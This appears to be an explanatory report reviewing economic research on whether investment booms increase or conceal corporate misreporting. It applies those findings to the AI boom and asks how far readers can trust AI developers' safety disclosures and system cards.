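# Whether investment booms hide misreporting, and what that implies for AI safety disclosures

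## The question and the terms it needs

Investors who cannot see inside a public company rely on the accounts it publishes, and some of those accounts are false. An investment boom is a period in which investors are unusually optimistic about an industry and capital is easy to raise. Economists have long suspected that booms both tempt more companies to publish false accounts and delay detection. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) describes this belief as almost as common as booms and busts themselves. Its examples include the 1920s, the "go-go" stock market of the 1960s, the debt-financed takeovers of the 1980s, and the long boom of the 1990s, which was followed by a recession and then by accounting scandals at large American companies.

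AI companies are now raising very large sums of money. Alongside their financial reports, the leading ones publish safety disclosures, which are documents that describe the risks of their models or how they handle those risks. Outsiders mostly cannot see the tests and decisions behind these documents. Does the experience with financial reports give readers a reason to distrust safety disclosures, and if so, what would justify trusting them?

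### An argument in four premises

The case for distrust runs as follows:

1. Investment booms increase misreporting or delay its discovery.
2. AI is in such a boom.
3. Safety disclosures share the features that make financial reports vulnerable.
4. Checks exist that would work where readers' own vigilance fails.

If all four hold, readers should not trust safety disclosures without such checks. This does not imply that anyone has misreported, because outsiders can lack a good way to tell even a fully accurate disclosure from an inaccurate one.

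The first premise combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. A boom might lead more companies to misreport, or it might delay the exposure of those that do without changing their number. Either would hurt people who rely on company reports, because more misreporting makes a larger share of those reports false, and slower exposure makes a company's clean record weaker evidence of honest reporting than it seems.

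The third premise looks the most open to challenge because it is an analogy. The research on booms concerns investors reading about profits. Regulators and safety researchers who read about a model's safeguards are not buying shares, and may read just as closely when markets rise. Without the fourth premise, the other three would support suspicion but offer no way to resolve it.

There is also a case for outside checks that does not depend on booms, and so would hold even if the first premise were false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent audits of the leading AI developers because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, because interpreting them takes expertise, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". The boom argument adds that readers may check least when companies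 gain most from a flattering report.

### Misreporting, fraud, selective reporting and optimism

Misreporting means publishing a false or misleading statement, whether or not anyone did so deliberately. A statement can be misleading because it leaves out something the reader needs. Fraud is misreporting that is intended to deceive and is material, meaning important enough to affect a reader's decision. Selective reporting means publishing true results while leaving out the unfavourable ones.

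An invented example shows how these differ from one another and from optimism. A developer tests whether its new model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, using five sets of requests. The model refuses at least 98% of the time on four sets, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where the attacker spreads the request over several messages. The developer then publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Each sentence below might appear in it.

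| Term | Invented sentence | Why the term fits |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting without fraud | "The model refused at least 98% of requests in every test set." | The sentence is false, but an employee copied it in good faith from a draft that predates the fifth test. |
| Fraud | "We looked for ways around the safeguard and found none that works reliably." | The executives who approved the sentence had seen the fifth result and wanted to keep a large customer. |
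| Selective reporting | "On four test sets, the model refused at least 98% of requests." | Every word is true, and the fifth result is missing. |
| Mere optimism | "We expect our safeguards to keep improving as our models do." | The company believes its forecast and holds no evidence against it. |

The boundary between misreporting and acceptable reporting is not sharp. Selective reporting counts as misreporting if the omitted result would have changed a reader's conclusion, as it surely would here. The optimistic sentence would be misleading if the company's engineers had already warned that the safeguards were falling behind.

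American securities law treats omissions in much the same way. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a rule that forbids both untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's other statements from misleading. One of its examples is the auction house Sotheby's. After the US Department of Justice indicted Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued because the company had not disclosed how much of its revenue depended on an arrangement with its rival Christie's. It had broken no accounting rule. Omissions of this kind, about an underlying legal violation, made up 35% of the securities cases in a dataset that the same three economists had assembled earlier. In a system card, omission may be the hardest form of misreporting to catch, since every number that a reader could check is correct.

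Intent is harder to prove than falsehood. Only a court can establish it, and Dyck and colleagues note that all the cases they study settled before a verdict, because directors' and officers' insurance does not pay out for executives whom a court convicts. They therefore use the term "alleged fraud". Most research on the subject likewise covers misreporting serious enough to draw a lawsuit or a regulator's attention, but offers little evidence of intent. Any lesson for AI companies must therefore also be about misreporting in general, whether or not it was deliberate.

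### Why a count of scandals is not enough

Researchers see only the misreporting that someone has caught. The share of companies caught equals the commission rate (the share that misreport in a period, caught or not) multiplied by the detection likelihood (the chance that a given case is ever discovered). Suppose that 12% of companies misreport and outsiders eventually expose a third of them. The share caught is then 4%, the same as if 6% misreported and outsiders exposed two thirds of them. So if the number of scandals doubles, either the commission rate or the detection likelihood may have doubled.

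The gap is probably large, since Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are exposed in normal times. They also plot the share of large US corporations engaged in misconduct that was later exposed, from 1997 to 2005. Excluding restated accounts, which are far more common, the share ranges from 1% to 4%, with a clear peak around 2000. The plot dates each case by when the misconduct took place rather than when it was exposed, which removes one source of confusion, but it still includes only exposed cases.

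The hump has two possible explanations. More companies may have lied at the height of the dot-com boom, and Dyck and colleagues note that the pattern fits earlier research that found this. Or companies may have lied at a steady rate, with the lies of 1999 and 2000 more likely to surface because the collapse of the energy company Enron in late 2001 led auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) to examine those years closely. A count of scandals cannot by itself show when the lying happened. For the same reason, a shortage of exposed falsehoods in system cards would be weak evidence that the cards are accurate.

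The chance of discovering misreporting depends on how hard people look, and this report distinguishes two ways of looking, monitoring and verification. Monitoring means spending money or effort to learn more about a company than its public report says, such as by phoning its customers to ask how business is going. In Povel and colleagues' model, an investor can either decide based on public information or pay to monitor the company and learn its true situation. Verification is the more specific task of checking a published claim against evidence that its author does not control. For example, an auditor can verify the account balance in a company's books by getting the balance directly from the bank.

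### What AI companies publish about safety

Three kinds of document or statement matter most. The first is the system card, which reports a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A typical card covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users or works around its instructions. The developer's staff write the card, usually for the day of release, and sometimes include findings from an outside assessor. An outside assessor is a person or body independent of the developer that examines its models, records or practices.

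A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. It might commit the company to tighter security against theft, for example, once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The system card usually contains the company's own judgement on whether a particular model has triggered a safeguard. A misleading test result can therefore misinform the public and also make it look as though an expensive safeguard was not required.

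A capability claim is a company's statement of how well its model performs, such as a score on a programming test in a launch announcement. Marketing and research staff write these claims largely for customers and investors, but inflated claims can also affect safety, because a customer who believes one may give the model work it cannot do reliably.

Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to find out whether promised AI safeguards exist. Investors now hear about safety directly from the companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned of safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition when it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

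All these readers have much the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely contains enough detail to establish the exact conditions of a test, whether its result applies in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. The selective sentence in the table above is an example of the last problem. Outside assessors currently help only partly. Developers usually grant them access to non-public material through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

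### How large the AI boom is

The second premise is the easiest to support. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total needs careful reading because it combines $1.3 trillion of future leases, some running for 30 years, with $1.9 trillion of other orders. Each company also reports its figures differently, and some of the money has nothing to do with data centres.

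Spending within the year is a firmer measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts 2026 capital expenditure at five companies at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in an article from Columbia Business School that AI infrastructure could absorb roughly 2.8% of GDP during the current build-out, more than the railroad boom did at its peak.

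Spending is only indirect evidence of an investment boom, though, because the term refers to investors' optimism and to how easily companies can raise capital. Venture capital and share sales are more direct evidence. Global venture funding reached a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026). *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that AI took almost two thirds of all venture funding in the third quarter.

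Anthropic then listed on 19 November. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that institutional investors had ordered about $400 billion of shares, and that the company set its price above its advertised range, about 41% higher than investors had paid in May. The first count of the money raised, $81.3 billion, already beat the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By early December the total had reached about $119.5 billion, including a private sale of shares to other companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At least one company that publishes system cards can therefore raise capital easily.

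Investors in late 2026 look optimistic and somewhat nervous. On 30 October, worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel helped cut the combined value of Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026). The company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion fell short of an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, EconoTimes notes. Investors' nervousness does not obviously weaken the argument, because Povel and colleagues find that the incentive to commit fraud is strongest in good times that are not exceptionally good.

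### A boom without a bubble or a crash

A boom need not be a bubble, in which prices rise above anything the assets will ever earn. The AI boom may turn out to be a bubble. The research firm Gartner calculates that data centres need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 and will get no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). But the four premises would still hold if Gartner were badly wrong and the spending paid off. The suspected mechanism is that people who already expect a company to be good see less reason to pay for a closer look at it. Well-founded optimism can have this effect as much as foolish optimism, and Povel and colleagues derive the pattern from a model in which every investor is perfectly rational.

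The argument also holds without a crash. Crashes help expose misreporting because investors who have lost money start asking where it went. If the AI boom fades gently or continues, false statements from these years may go undetected for longer. But a false safety disclosure can cause harm before the market falls. A hospital that adopts a model because its system card overstates a safeguard carries the risk from the first day of use.

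## Why rational investors check less in good times

Povel and colleagues use a small mathematical model to work out when well-founded optimism stops investors from checking, and when a weak company can profit from this by publishing a false report. They find that fraud does not simply rise in booms, and the details affect which remedies would work.

### The investor's choice

Each firm in the model wants money for one project. A good firm's project earns its investor an average profit of Ng, and a bad firm's project loses an average of Nb. Managers know which type of firm they run, but investors know only µ, the share of good firms among all those seeking money. A high µ means good times. Managers of both types want funding because running a funded firm brings them personal benefits worth C.

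Investors start with a free public report, which is either high or low. A good firm produces a high report with probability γ, and an honest bad firm does so by luck with a smaller probability β. The manager of a bad firm can cheat by misstating its results. Cheating raises the chance of a high report by δ and lowers the manager's payoff by f, which accounts for the effort and the risk of later punishment.

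After reading the report, an investor can refuse the firm, fund it unchecked, or monitor it. Monitoring costs m and reveals the firm's type, so the investor then funds only a good firm. If p is the probability that the firm is good, given its report, the investor's expected profits are:

- refuse: 0
- monitor: p × Ng − m
- fund unchecked: p × Ng − (1 − p) × Nb

A check costs m every time and saves the investor Nb only if the firm is bad, which has probability 1 − p. Investors therefore fund the firm without checking once (1 − p) × Nb falls below m, which happens when p rises above 1 − m/Nb.

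As an invented example, suppose a good project earns $1 million, a bad one loses $1 million, and a check costs $200,000. The threshold is then 80%, so an investor who is at least 80% sure a firm is good does not check it. Suppose also that 80% of good firms, 30% of honest bad firms and 60% of cheating bad firms produce high reports. (In symbols, Ng = Nb = 1, m = 0.2, γ = 0.8, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.3.) Finally, suppose f is less than δC, so cheating is worthwhile if a high report secures funding and a low one does not.

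### From No-Trust to Fund-Everything

When only half of all firms are good, a high report would make investors 73% sure that a firm is good, even if no firm cheated. Investors need to be 80% sure to skip checking, so they check even firms with high reports. A bad firm then gains nothing from a high report, so none of them cheat. Povel and colleagues call this the No-Trust regime. With these numbers, it lasts until µ, the share of good firms, reaches 0.60.

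In the next regime, Skeptical, some bad firms cheat and investors check some of the firms that report high. At µ = 0.70, the stable outcome is for 56% of bad firms to cheat. A high report then leaves investors exactly 80% sure that the firm is good, and they check some high-report firms and fund the others without checking. If no bad firm cheated, investors would be 86% sure and would fund without checking, so every bad firm would want to cheat. If every bad firm cheated, investors would be only 76% sure and would check every time, so cheating would be pointless. As µ rises, it takes more cheating to keep investors in doubt, so a larger share of bad firms cheats.

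From µ = 0.75 to 0.89, the Trust-Signals regime, investors trust a high report even though every bad firm is cheating. This regime is the clearest example of rational investors letting fraud pass. At µ = 0.85, about 12% of the firms with high reports are bad. Checking a firm with a high report costs $200,000 and saves the investor $117,000 on average, so even an investor who knows that every bad firm is cheating does better by not checking.

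In still better times, investors begin to fund some firms with low reports as well, since a low report now probably comes from a good firm that had bad luck. Bad firms then have some chance of funding without cheating, so fewer of them cheat. At µ = 0.92, in the middle of this Optimistic regime, 42% cheat. Above 0.93, investors fund every firm, and none needs to cheat.

| Regime | Share of good firms (µ) | Investors' response to a high report | Investors' response to a low report | Bad firms that cheat |
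|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trust | Below 0.60 | Check or refuse | Check or refuse | None |
| Skeptical | 0.60 to 0.75 | Check some, fund the rest | Check | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| Trust-Signals | 0.75 to 0.89 | Fund | Check | All |
| Optimistic | 0.89 to 0.93 | Fund | Check some, fund the rest | Falls from 100% to 0% |
| Fund-Everything | Above 0.93 | Fund | Fund | None |

The last column gives percentages of bad firms. The commission rate, which is the share of all firms that cheat, peaks earlier. It rises from 17% at µ = 0.70 to 25% at µ = 0.75, then falls to 15% at µ = 0.85 as bad firms become scarcer, and to about 3% at µ = 0.92. The peak still occurs in good times, since the average project earns its investor $500,000 at µ = 0.75.

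Fraud clusters in good times only because investors can check firms. If a check cost more than $500,000 in this example, it would never be worthwhile. Every bad firm would then cheat when µ was between 0.43 and 0.67, a range that spans the point where the average project just breaks even. Povel and colleagues call these "so-so" times. Affordable checks protect investors in so-so times, and investors lose that protection only when times are good enough that they stop checking.

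The late 1990s seem to fit the model. Investors were so sure of internet firms that they financed start-ups with untested business models, and few accusations of fraud followed. They were also keen on telecoms firms, but they studied those firms' accounts and avoided the ones with bad news. WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing, Nortel and Lucent all later faced accusations of fraudulent or misleading accounting. The internet firms would have been in or near the model's Fund-Everything regime, and the telecoms firms somewhat below it. This comparison is only suggestive, because it was made after the scandals were known and does not measure investors' beliefs about either industry. Internet start-ups may also have had less to falsify because they had few profits to report.

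### How sensible remedies can increase fraud

In the model, making checks cheaper or reports more informative can increase fraud rather than reduce it. The table shows the share of bad firms that cheat after each change, with everything else unchanged.

| Change | µ = 0.70 | µ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 42% |
| A check costs $100,000 instead of $200,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% of good firms produce high reports, instead of 80% | 75% | 100% |

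Halving the cost of a check raises the threshold for unchecked funding from 80% to 90%. At µ = 0.70, even a high report no longer clears that threshold, so investors check every firm they might fund, and cheating stops. At µ = 0.92, a high report still clears the threshold, but a low one now always leads to a check. A bad firm with a low report used to have some chance of getting funded without a check. Now it needs a high report to get funded, so every bad firm cheats. Cheaper checks therefore reduce fraud in moderately good times and increase it in very good ones. Povel and colleagues note that computers made it much cheaper to examine companies during the 1990s, and that the decade still ended in a wave of fraud.

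More informative reports can lead to more fraud because investors trust them more. If 90% of good firms produce high reports, a high report is stronger evidence that a firm is good at µ = 0.70, so more bad firms can cheat before investors become suspicious. Fraud also increases if bad firms become less likely to look good by luck. If that probability falls from 30% to 20%, the share of bad firms that cheat at µ = 0.70 rises from 56% to 89%. In this second case, though, 47% of bad firms end up with high reports both before and after the change, because the additional fraud offsets the drop in lucky reports, so investors are no worse informed. A reform could therefore increase fraud without making investors' decisions worse, or the reverse.

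So far we have assumed that everyone knows µ. Real investors have to estimate it, and their estimates lag behind changes in it. Suppose everyone believes that µ is 0.85 when it has just fallen to 0.60. Investors continue to trust high reports, and every bad firm continues to cheat. Investors expect 15% of firms to be cheating, but the true figure is 40%. Among the firms they fund unchecked, a third are bad, while they expect 12%. If they had known that µ was 0.60, they would have checked every high report, and no firm would have gained by cheating.

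Povel and colleagues use this lag to explain why fraud peaks as a boom ends. Fraud also prolongs the lag, because investors learn less about the economy from false reports. Even managers who cheat are surprised when the boom ends, since they know their own firm is in trouble but not how many others are. Some may cheat because they believe their rivals' false results. WorldCom's reports seem to have put pressure on its competitors in this way.

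The model covers detection in much less detail. It includes the risk of punishment in the fixed cost f, and a bad firm's fraud is discovered, if at all, after its project fails. The model therefore supports the claim that good times can lead more firms to commit fraud, but it does not show that good times make fraud less likely to be detected.

### What would reduce fraud in the model

Povel and colleagues conclude that, to be effective, "disclosure laws must directly make fraud more difficult". Requiring an auditor to confirm a company's figures with banks and customers makes a dishonest report harder to produce, whereas requiring the company to publish more figures makes an honest report more informative. They doubted that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, would prevent fraud as well as its supporters hoped, because investors might rely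 more on the improved disclosures and monitor less.

They are also sceptical of telling investors to be more careful. Trusting public reports may have been the right decision given what investors knew, and the pattern of fraud in good times arises only if investors already decide carefully when to check.

In the Skeptical regime, heavier penalties for cheating lead investors to check less often but do not change how often bad firms cheat. Suppose that the cost of cheating, f, is half of δC, the most that a manager can expect to gain by cheating. Investors then check half of the firms with high reports. If f rises to 80% of δC, they check only a fifth of them. At µ = 0.70, 56% of bad firms cheat in both cases. Cheating stops altogether only when f reaches δC, which makes it unprofitable even if nobody checks. In practice, managers differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so a tougher rule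 might stop some of them and not others.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Several of the model's odd results arise because investors want good projects and have no interest in catching fraud for its own sake. In very good times, they examine the firms that look bad and ignore the ones that look good, even though all the successful cheats look good. Someone whose job was to find false reports would do the opposite. Suppose a public body checked high-report firms at random in all conditions. If f were half of δC, checking slightly more than half of those firms would make cheating unprofitable.

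Investors would not pay for these checks themselves. At µ = 0.85, a check costs $200,000 but saves the investor only $117,000 while all bad firms cheat, and about $62,000 once they have stopped. Each check saves the investor less as the checks deter more cheating. Regulators who read AI safety disclosures may resemble the public body more than the investors.

The assumption that monitoring always reveals the truth is less important. Povel and colleagues point out that monitoring only has to be more accurate than the public report and harder for a cheat to distort. Even this weaker condition can fail, since a manager who forges invoices for the auditor can also show them to a visiting investor. If monitoring revealed nothing beyond the report, investors would never pay for it, and fraud would move back to so-so times. The theory therefore fits best where outsiders can learn the truth if they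 make the effort.

In the model, managers also have no time to approach another investor. In a real boom, a manager who is asked to wait for a check can often take someone else's money, so an investor who insists on one may lose the deal. That risk has the same effect as raising m. At $300,000 a check, every bad firm would cheat at µ = 0.70, but none would at µ = 0.92.

The least realistic assumption may be that only bad firms cheat. Povel and colleagues relax it in an extension, where good firms sometimes cheat in poor times because investors would otherwise reject them without checking. This fraud is fairly harmless because it makes good firms look good. When checks are cheap, it never occurs in the same conditions as fraud by bad firms. But a profitable company may also exaggerate to get better terms.

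Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, study this motive with a model fitted to American public companies from 2003 to 2019. Any company not already under scrutiny can inflate its profits to raise money more cheaply. Each extra percentage point of reported profitability reduces the cost of outside finance by about 1.8%. Regulators or auditors have only a 2.1% chance each year of catching a company that is misreporting, and the average penalty is roughly 1.2% of its assets. Most of the cost of being caught comes from having to report honestly for a while.

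These estimates make it plausible that fraud costs little enough to be profitable, as the earlier model requires. They are less certain than they look, because the behaviour of undetected misreporters has to be inferred from the cases that came to light. They also suggest that misreporting may persist at the top of a boom, when bad companies are scarce, because good companies may exaggerate too.

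### Irrational optimism and careless lenders

A more familiar explanation is that investors become irrationally optimistic. Povel and colleagues accept that this may happen and that it would strengthen their results, because it widens the gap between the expected number of bad firms and the true one. But credulity alone cannot explain fraud, because a bad firm has no reason to cheat if investors fund every firm. It gains from cheating when investors read reports and act on them.

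Some evidence suggests that optimism in booms is mistaken and not just unlucky. In a model by Gemmi (2022), inattentive banks underestimate their borrowers' risk of default and earn poor returns after credit booms. Gemmi notes that the poor returns match existing evidence. A downturn would sometimes surprise rational lenders, but their returns after booms should not be predictably bad.

Gemmi attributes part of the inattention to how managers are paid. Managers whose pay rises with their company's gains but falls little with its losses have less reason to find out about risks, and so become too optimistic in booms. The two explanations therefore overlap, because ignoring a risk can be sensible for the manager but a mistake for the company. This account also offers a remedy that the purely rational one lacks, which is to make the people who decide whether to check bear more of the losses.

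### Short-term pay and late bad news

Another theory concerns executive pay. In *Essays in Macroeconomics, Corporate Finance, and Social Learning* (Hertzberg, 2004), a company's owners must decide whether to reward its manager for short-term or long-term results. Short-term results are a better guide to how hard the manager has worked, but a manager whose company is doing badly can inflate them, which lowers the company's future value. Long-term rewards prevent this but cost more.

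Owners therefore weigh the extra expense against the chance that the manager will have something to hide. In good times that chance is small, so they choose short-term pay and accept some manipulation. If they can also choose how closely to audit the manager, they audit less as they become more confident. Investors who skip a check reason similarly, but here the company's own owners are checking less.

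In this theory, when managers inflate weak results, outsiders learn the truth only later, from the company's long-term performance. Bad news accumulates during the boom and comes out quickly afterwards, when owners switch managers to long-term pay. By the end of a long boom, many companies have good results that might be false, so bad news about the economy casts doubt on all of them at once.

Povel and colleagues object that companies began to tie executives' pay closely to share prices only in the early 1990s, during a recession, whereas the association between booms and fraud is much older. They add that Hertzberg's theory does not explain why telecoms firms misreported more than internet firms did. Hertzberg concedes that this type of pay probably did not cause earlier waves of fraud, but argues that the same trade-off arises whenever one person hires another and can reward either quick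 results or final ones. Both theories can be true.

A separate chapter of Hertzberg's thesis suggests that owners may want reports to be vague. If investors disagree about a company and pessimists cannot easily bet against it, uncertainty encourages speculation in its shares, which benefits the founders. Investors also learn about each company from its competitors' reports, so one company's vagueness makes vagueness more attractive to the others. As a result, an industry's reports can end up all precise or all vague. These incentives would lead companies to omit or obscure information more than to invent profits.

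### Managers who need a high share price

In *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, Kedia and Philippon (2006) model managers who own shares and want to sell them at a high price. Outsiders can see how many people a company hires and how much it invests, so a manager who pretends that a weak company is thriving must also expand it as if it were. The theory predicts that misreporting companies will grow too fast, then shrink when they are exposed.

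To test this, Kedia and Philippon used a US government list of companies that corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 because of accounting irregularities. They compared these companies with others of similar age and initial size in the same industry. While misreporting, the companies increased their workforces about 4.1 percentage points a year faster than the comparison group, and their property and equipment 4.4 points faster. Afterwards, their workforces grew 4.4 points more slowly than the comparison group's, and their property and equipment 5.6 points more slowly. In the extreme case, Enron's assets nearly tripled in the three years to 2000, and its workforce later fell from more than 20,000 to about 500.

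Honest over-optimism does not explain the pattern well. Chief executives of the misreporting companies cashed in more of their share options while the accounts were false than chief executives of comparable companies did, which would be unlikely if they believed their own figures. The pattern also appears among companies that corrected their accounts before the 2000 crash, and in slow-growing industries, so it was not only a product of the dot-com bubble.

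The typical misreporter had been successful, growing faster than similar companies before it began misreporting. Kedia and Philippon conclude that these companies' prospects had worsened and that managers hid the change. In the model of Povel and colleagues, by contrast, a bad firm has been bad from the start and is seeking its first funding, though they note that the model could equally describe a manager trying to stay in charge of an existing company. Kedia and Philippon's study includes only companies whose misreporting came to light, and it does not measure how much anyone checked them. It is good evidence about why managers misreport, but little evidence about whether investors check less in booms.

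In a draft of the same work, Kedia and Philippon (2005) link misreporting to share valuations. If shares trade at 20 times earnings, each dollar of invented profit can add as much as $20 to the company's apparent value, so higher valuations make lying more rewarding. If a manager's expected punishment is ten times their personal share of the invented profit, the draft's formula implies that no manager of a weak company lies when shares trade at 10 times earnings or less. The proportion who lie rises to 18% at 12 times earnings, 45% at 15 times, and 91% at 20 times.

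The draft also compares share valuations with the number of enforcement actions brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from 1936 to 2003. After an adjustment for the growing number of listed companies, valuations account statistically for about half of the variation in enforcement. The authors acknowledge that a rise in enforcement could reflect more fraud, more scrutiny or both.

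The theories disagree most about the top of a boom. Kedia and Philippon argue that managers have the most to gain from lying when valuations are highest, while Povel and colleagues argue that bad firms can by then get funding without lying. Tracy Yue Wang, Andrew Winton and Xiaoyun Yu have since compared investors' beliefs about an industry with fraud among US firms, in research described in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013).

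## Whether companies misreport more in booms

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, tested the model of Povel and colleagues on American companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. These companies resemble the firm in the model because they seek money from investors who know little about them and must decide how closely to investigate. As the model predicts, companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic.

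Two mechanisms seem to produce this pattern. Povel and colleagues argue that investors' monitoring varied with their beliefs about an industry, and Hertzberg argues that the use of short-term executive pay also varied with those beliefs.

An earlier version of the study, covering 1995 to 2002, found that venture capitalists monitored companies for the sake of their returns, while underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares, did so to protect their reputations. Each exposed fraud hurts an underwriter's reputation however well its other clients do, so its reason to monitor should weaken less in a boom than an investor's. But underwriters also earn a fee on every offering, and a boom brings more offerings.

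The contrast between internet and telecoms companies in the late 1990s is weaker evidence. Winton told the Carlson School of Management that the evidence on internet companies was anecdotal, and that investors' closer scrutiny of telecoms companies helped expose some of the fraud there. Internet companies may therefore have misreported just as often, but to investors who never examined their accounts. To rule this out, researchers have to separately estimate how often companies misreport and how likely they are to be caught.

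### Separating misreporting from getting caught

Wang, Winton and Yu used a pair of linked equations called a bivariate probit. One estimates the chance that a company commits fraud, and the other estimates the chance that someone detects the fraud if it occurs. Researchers can observe only the product of the two, so the method needs events that affect detection but could not have influenced the earlier decision to cheat. Later studies with the same method use share price collapses, bursts of unusual trading, and waves of corrected accounts elsewhere in the industry.

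Suppose, for example, that outsiders catch 1% of the companies whose share prices hold up, and 3% of those whose prices later collapse for reasons no manager foresaw. The collapse cannot have affected the decision to cheat, so it must have tripled the chance of getting caught. Now suppose share prices collapse at half of the companies in optimistic industries and at none of the companies in other industries. Outsiders will catch 2% of the companies in optimistic industries and 1% of the rest, even if both groups cheated equally often. A simple count would suggest that optimism had doubled fraud, while the two equations would correctly show that the whole difference came from detection.

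The method's accuracy depends on how well it models detection. If optimism makes outsiders slower to notice fraud, and the detection equation does not allow for this, the method will count undetected fraud as honest reporting and underestimate the effect of booms. The method could also overestimate fraud after Enron's collapse, when scrutiny reached even companies whose shares had not fallen far, by counting the resulting detections as extra fraud.

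### Optimism about a single company

A *Journal of Business Ethics* study of American companies applied the same method to a longer period, 1996 to 2012, and to optimism about individual companies as well as industries. It compared 830 company-years of intentional misstatement with about 65,000 company-years with no known misstatement. It measured optimism before the misstatement began, mainly by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

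Misstatement rose with both kinds of optimism, then fell when optimism was very high. In a simple test of industries alone, counting only exposed cases, an increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) in an industry's Q raised the probability of misstatement by about 0.23 percentage points. This is an increase of nearly a fifth, since the sample contains about 1.3 exposed cases per 100 company-years. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

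Optimism about the company itself mattered more. In a test that included both, a one-standard-deviation increase in the company's own Q raised the probability by 0.58 points, while the same increase for the industry raised it by only 0.12. The larger figure partly reflects something other than booms, since investors may examine a favourite company too little even when its industry isn't booming.

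The study's coefficients imply that an industry's risk of misstatement rises with valuations until the typical company is worth about 2.3 times its assets, and then falls. For an individual company the turning point is around 25 times, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. The median company that misstated its accounts was worth only 1.56 times its assets. So for nearly all companies, the risk of misstatement rose with optimism about the company, and it fell only for a few with extraordinary valuations.

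The researchers also repeated their analysis for honest accounting errors, which occurred in 4,360 company-years, and found no relationship with optimism. Someone has to discover errors too, so if optimism only changed how closely people checked old accounts, errors should have shown a similar pattern. This is good evidence that optimism affects how often companies intentionally misreport, not only how often they are caught, but it isn't conclusive because a suspicious investigator may be more likely to classify a misstatement as intentional.

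The bivariate probit does not settle this question either, because the study's detection equation leaves out investors' optimism. The study therefore assumes that fraud committed in optimistic times is as easy to discover as other fraud, once factors such as share-price collapses are taken into account. That assumption is false if booms delay discovery.

### Start-ups first funded in hot markets

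Start-ups provide a test in a different market and a more recent period. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, searched court records, regulators' announcements and news reports for fraud allegations against American start-ups backed by venture capital. The figures below come from the February version, which covers 614 start-ups founded since 2000. The latest revision covers 654.

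Of the 614 cases, 85 are lawsuits that the plaintiffs withdrew or a court dismissed, and 17 are allegations or investigations known only from news reports. Dyck, Fang and colleagues include them because courts often dismiss suits on procedural grounds. In about a quarter of the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the start-up had misrepresented its product. The blood-testing company Theranos, for example, misled patients and doctors as well as investors about what its technology could do. False claims about a product resemble an AI company's capability claims more closely than invented profits do.

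To measure how hot a market was, the researchers divided each start-up's valuation by the total amount it had raised. A start-up worth $10 million that has raised $2 million has a multiple of 5. They averaged these multiples over all early-stage deals in the same sector and year, and asked whether start-ups that raised their first round in hotter markets were more likely to face a fraud allegation later. The sample includes 63,581 start-ups with first rounds between 2000 and 2021, and 0.91% of them eventually faced a fraud allegation.

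The table shows the estimated effect of a market that is hotter by one standard deviation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Increase in later fraud allegations | Range for the increase | Share of start-ups accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 27% | 0% to 53% | 1.15% |
| Direct comparison, adjusted for the start-up's age, valuation and funds raised | 29% | 2% to 56% | 1.18% |
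| Using earlier flows of money into buyout funds | 139% | 18% to 260% | 2.17% |
| Using buyout flows, with the same adjustments | 142% | 16% to 267% | 2.20% |

The direct comparison could make hot markets look less harmful than they are, because a sector with excellent prospects may have both high valuations and founders with little to hide. The researchers therefore looked for a source of high valuations unrelated to the quality of start-ups.

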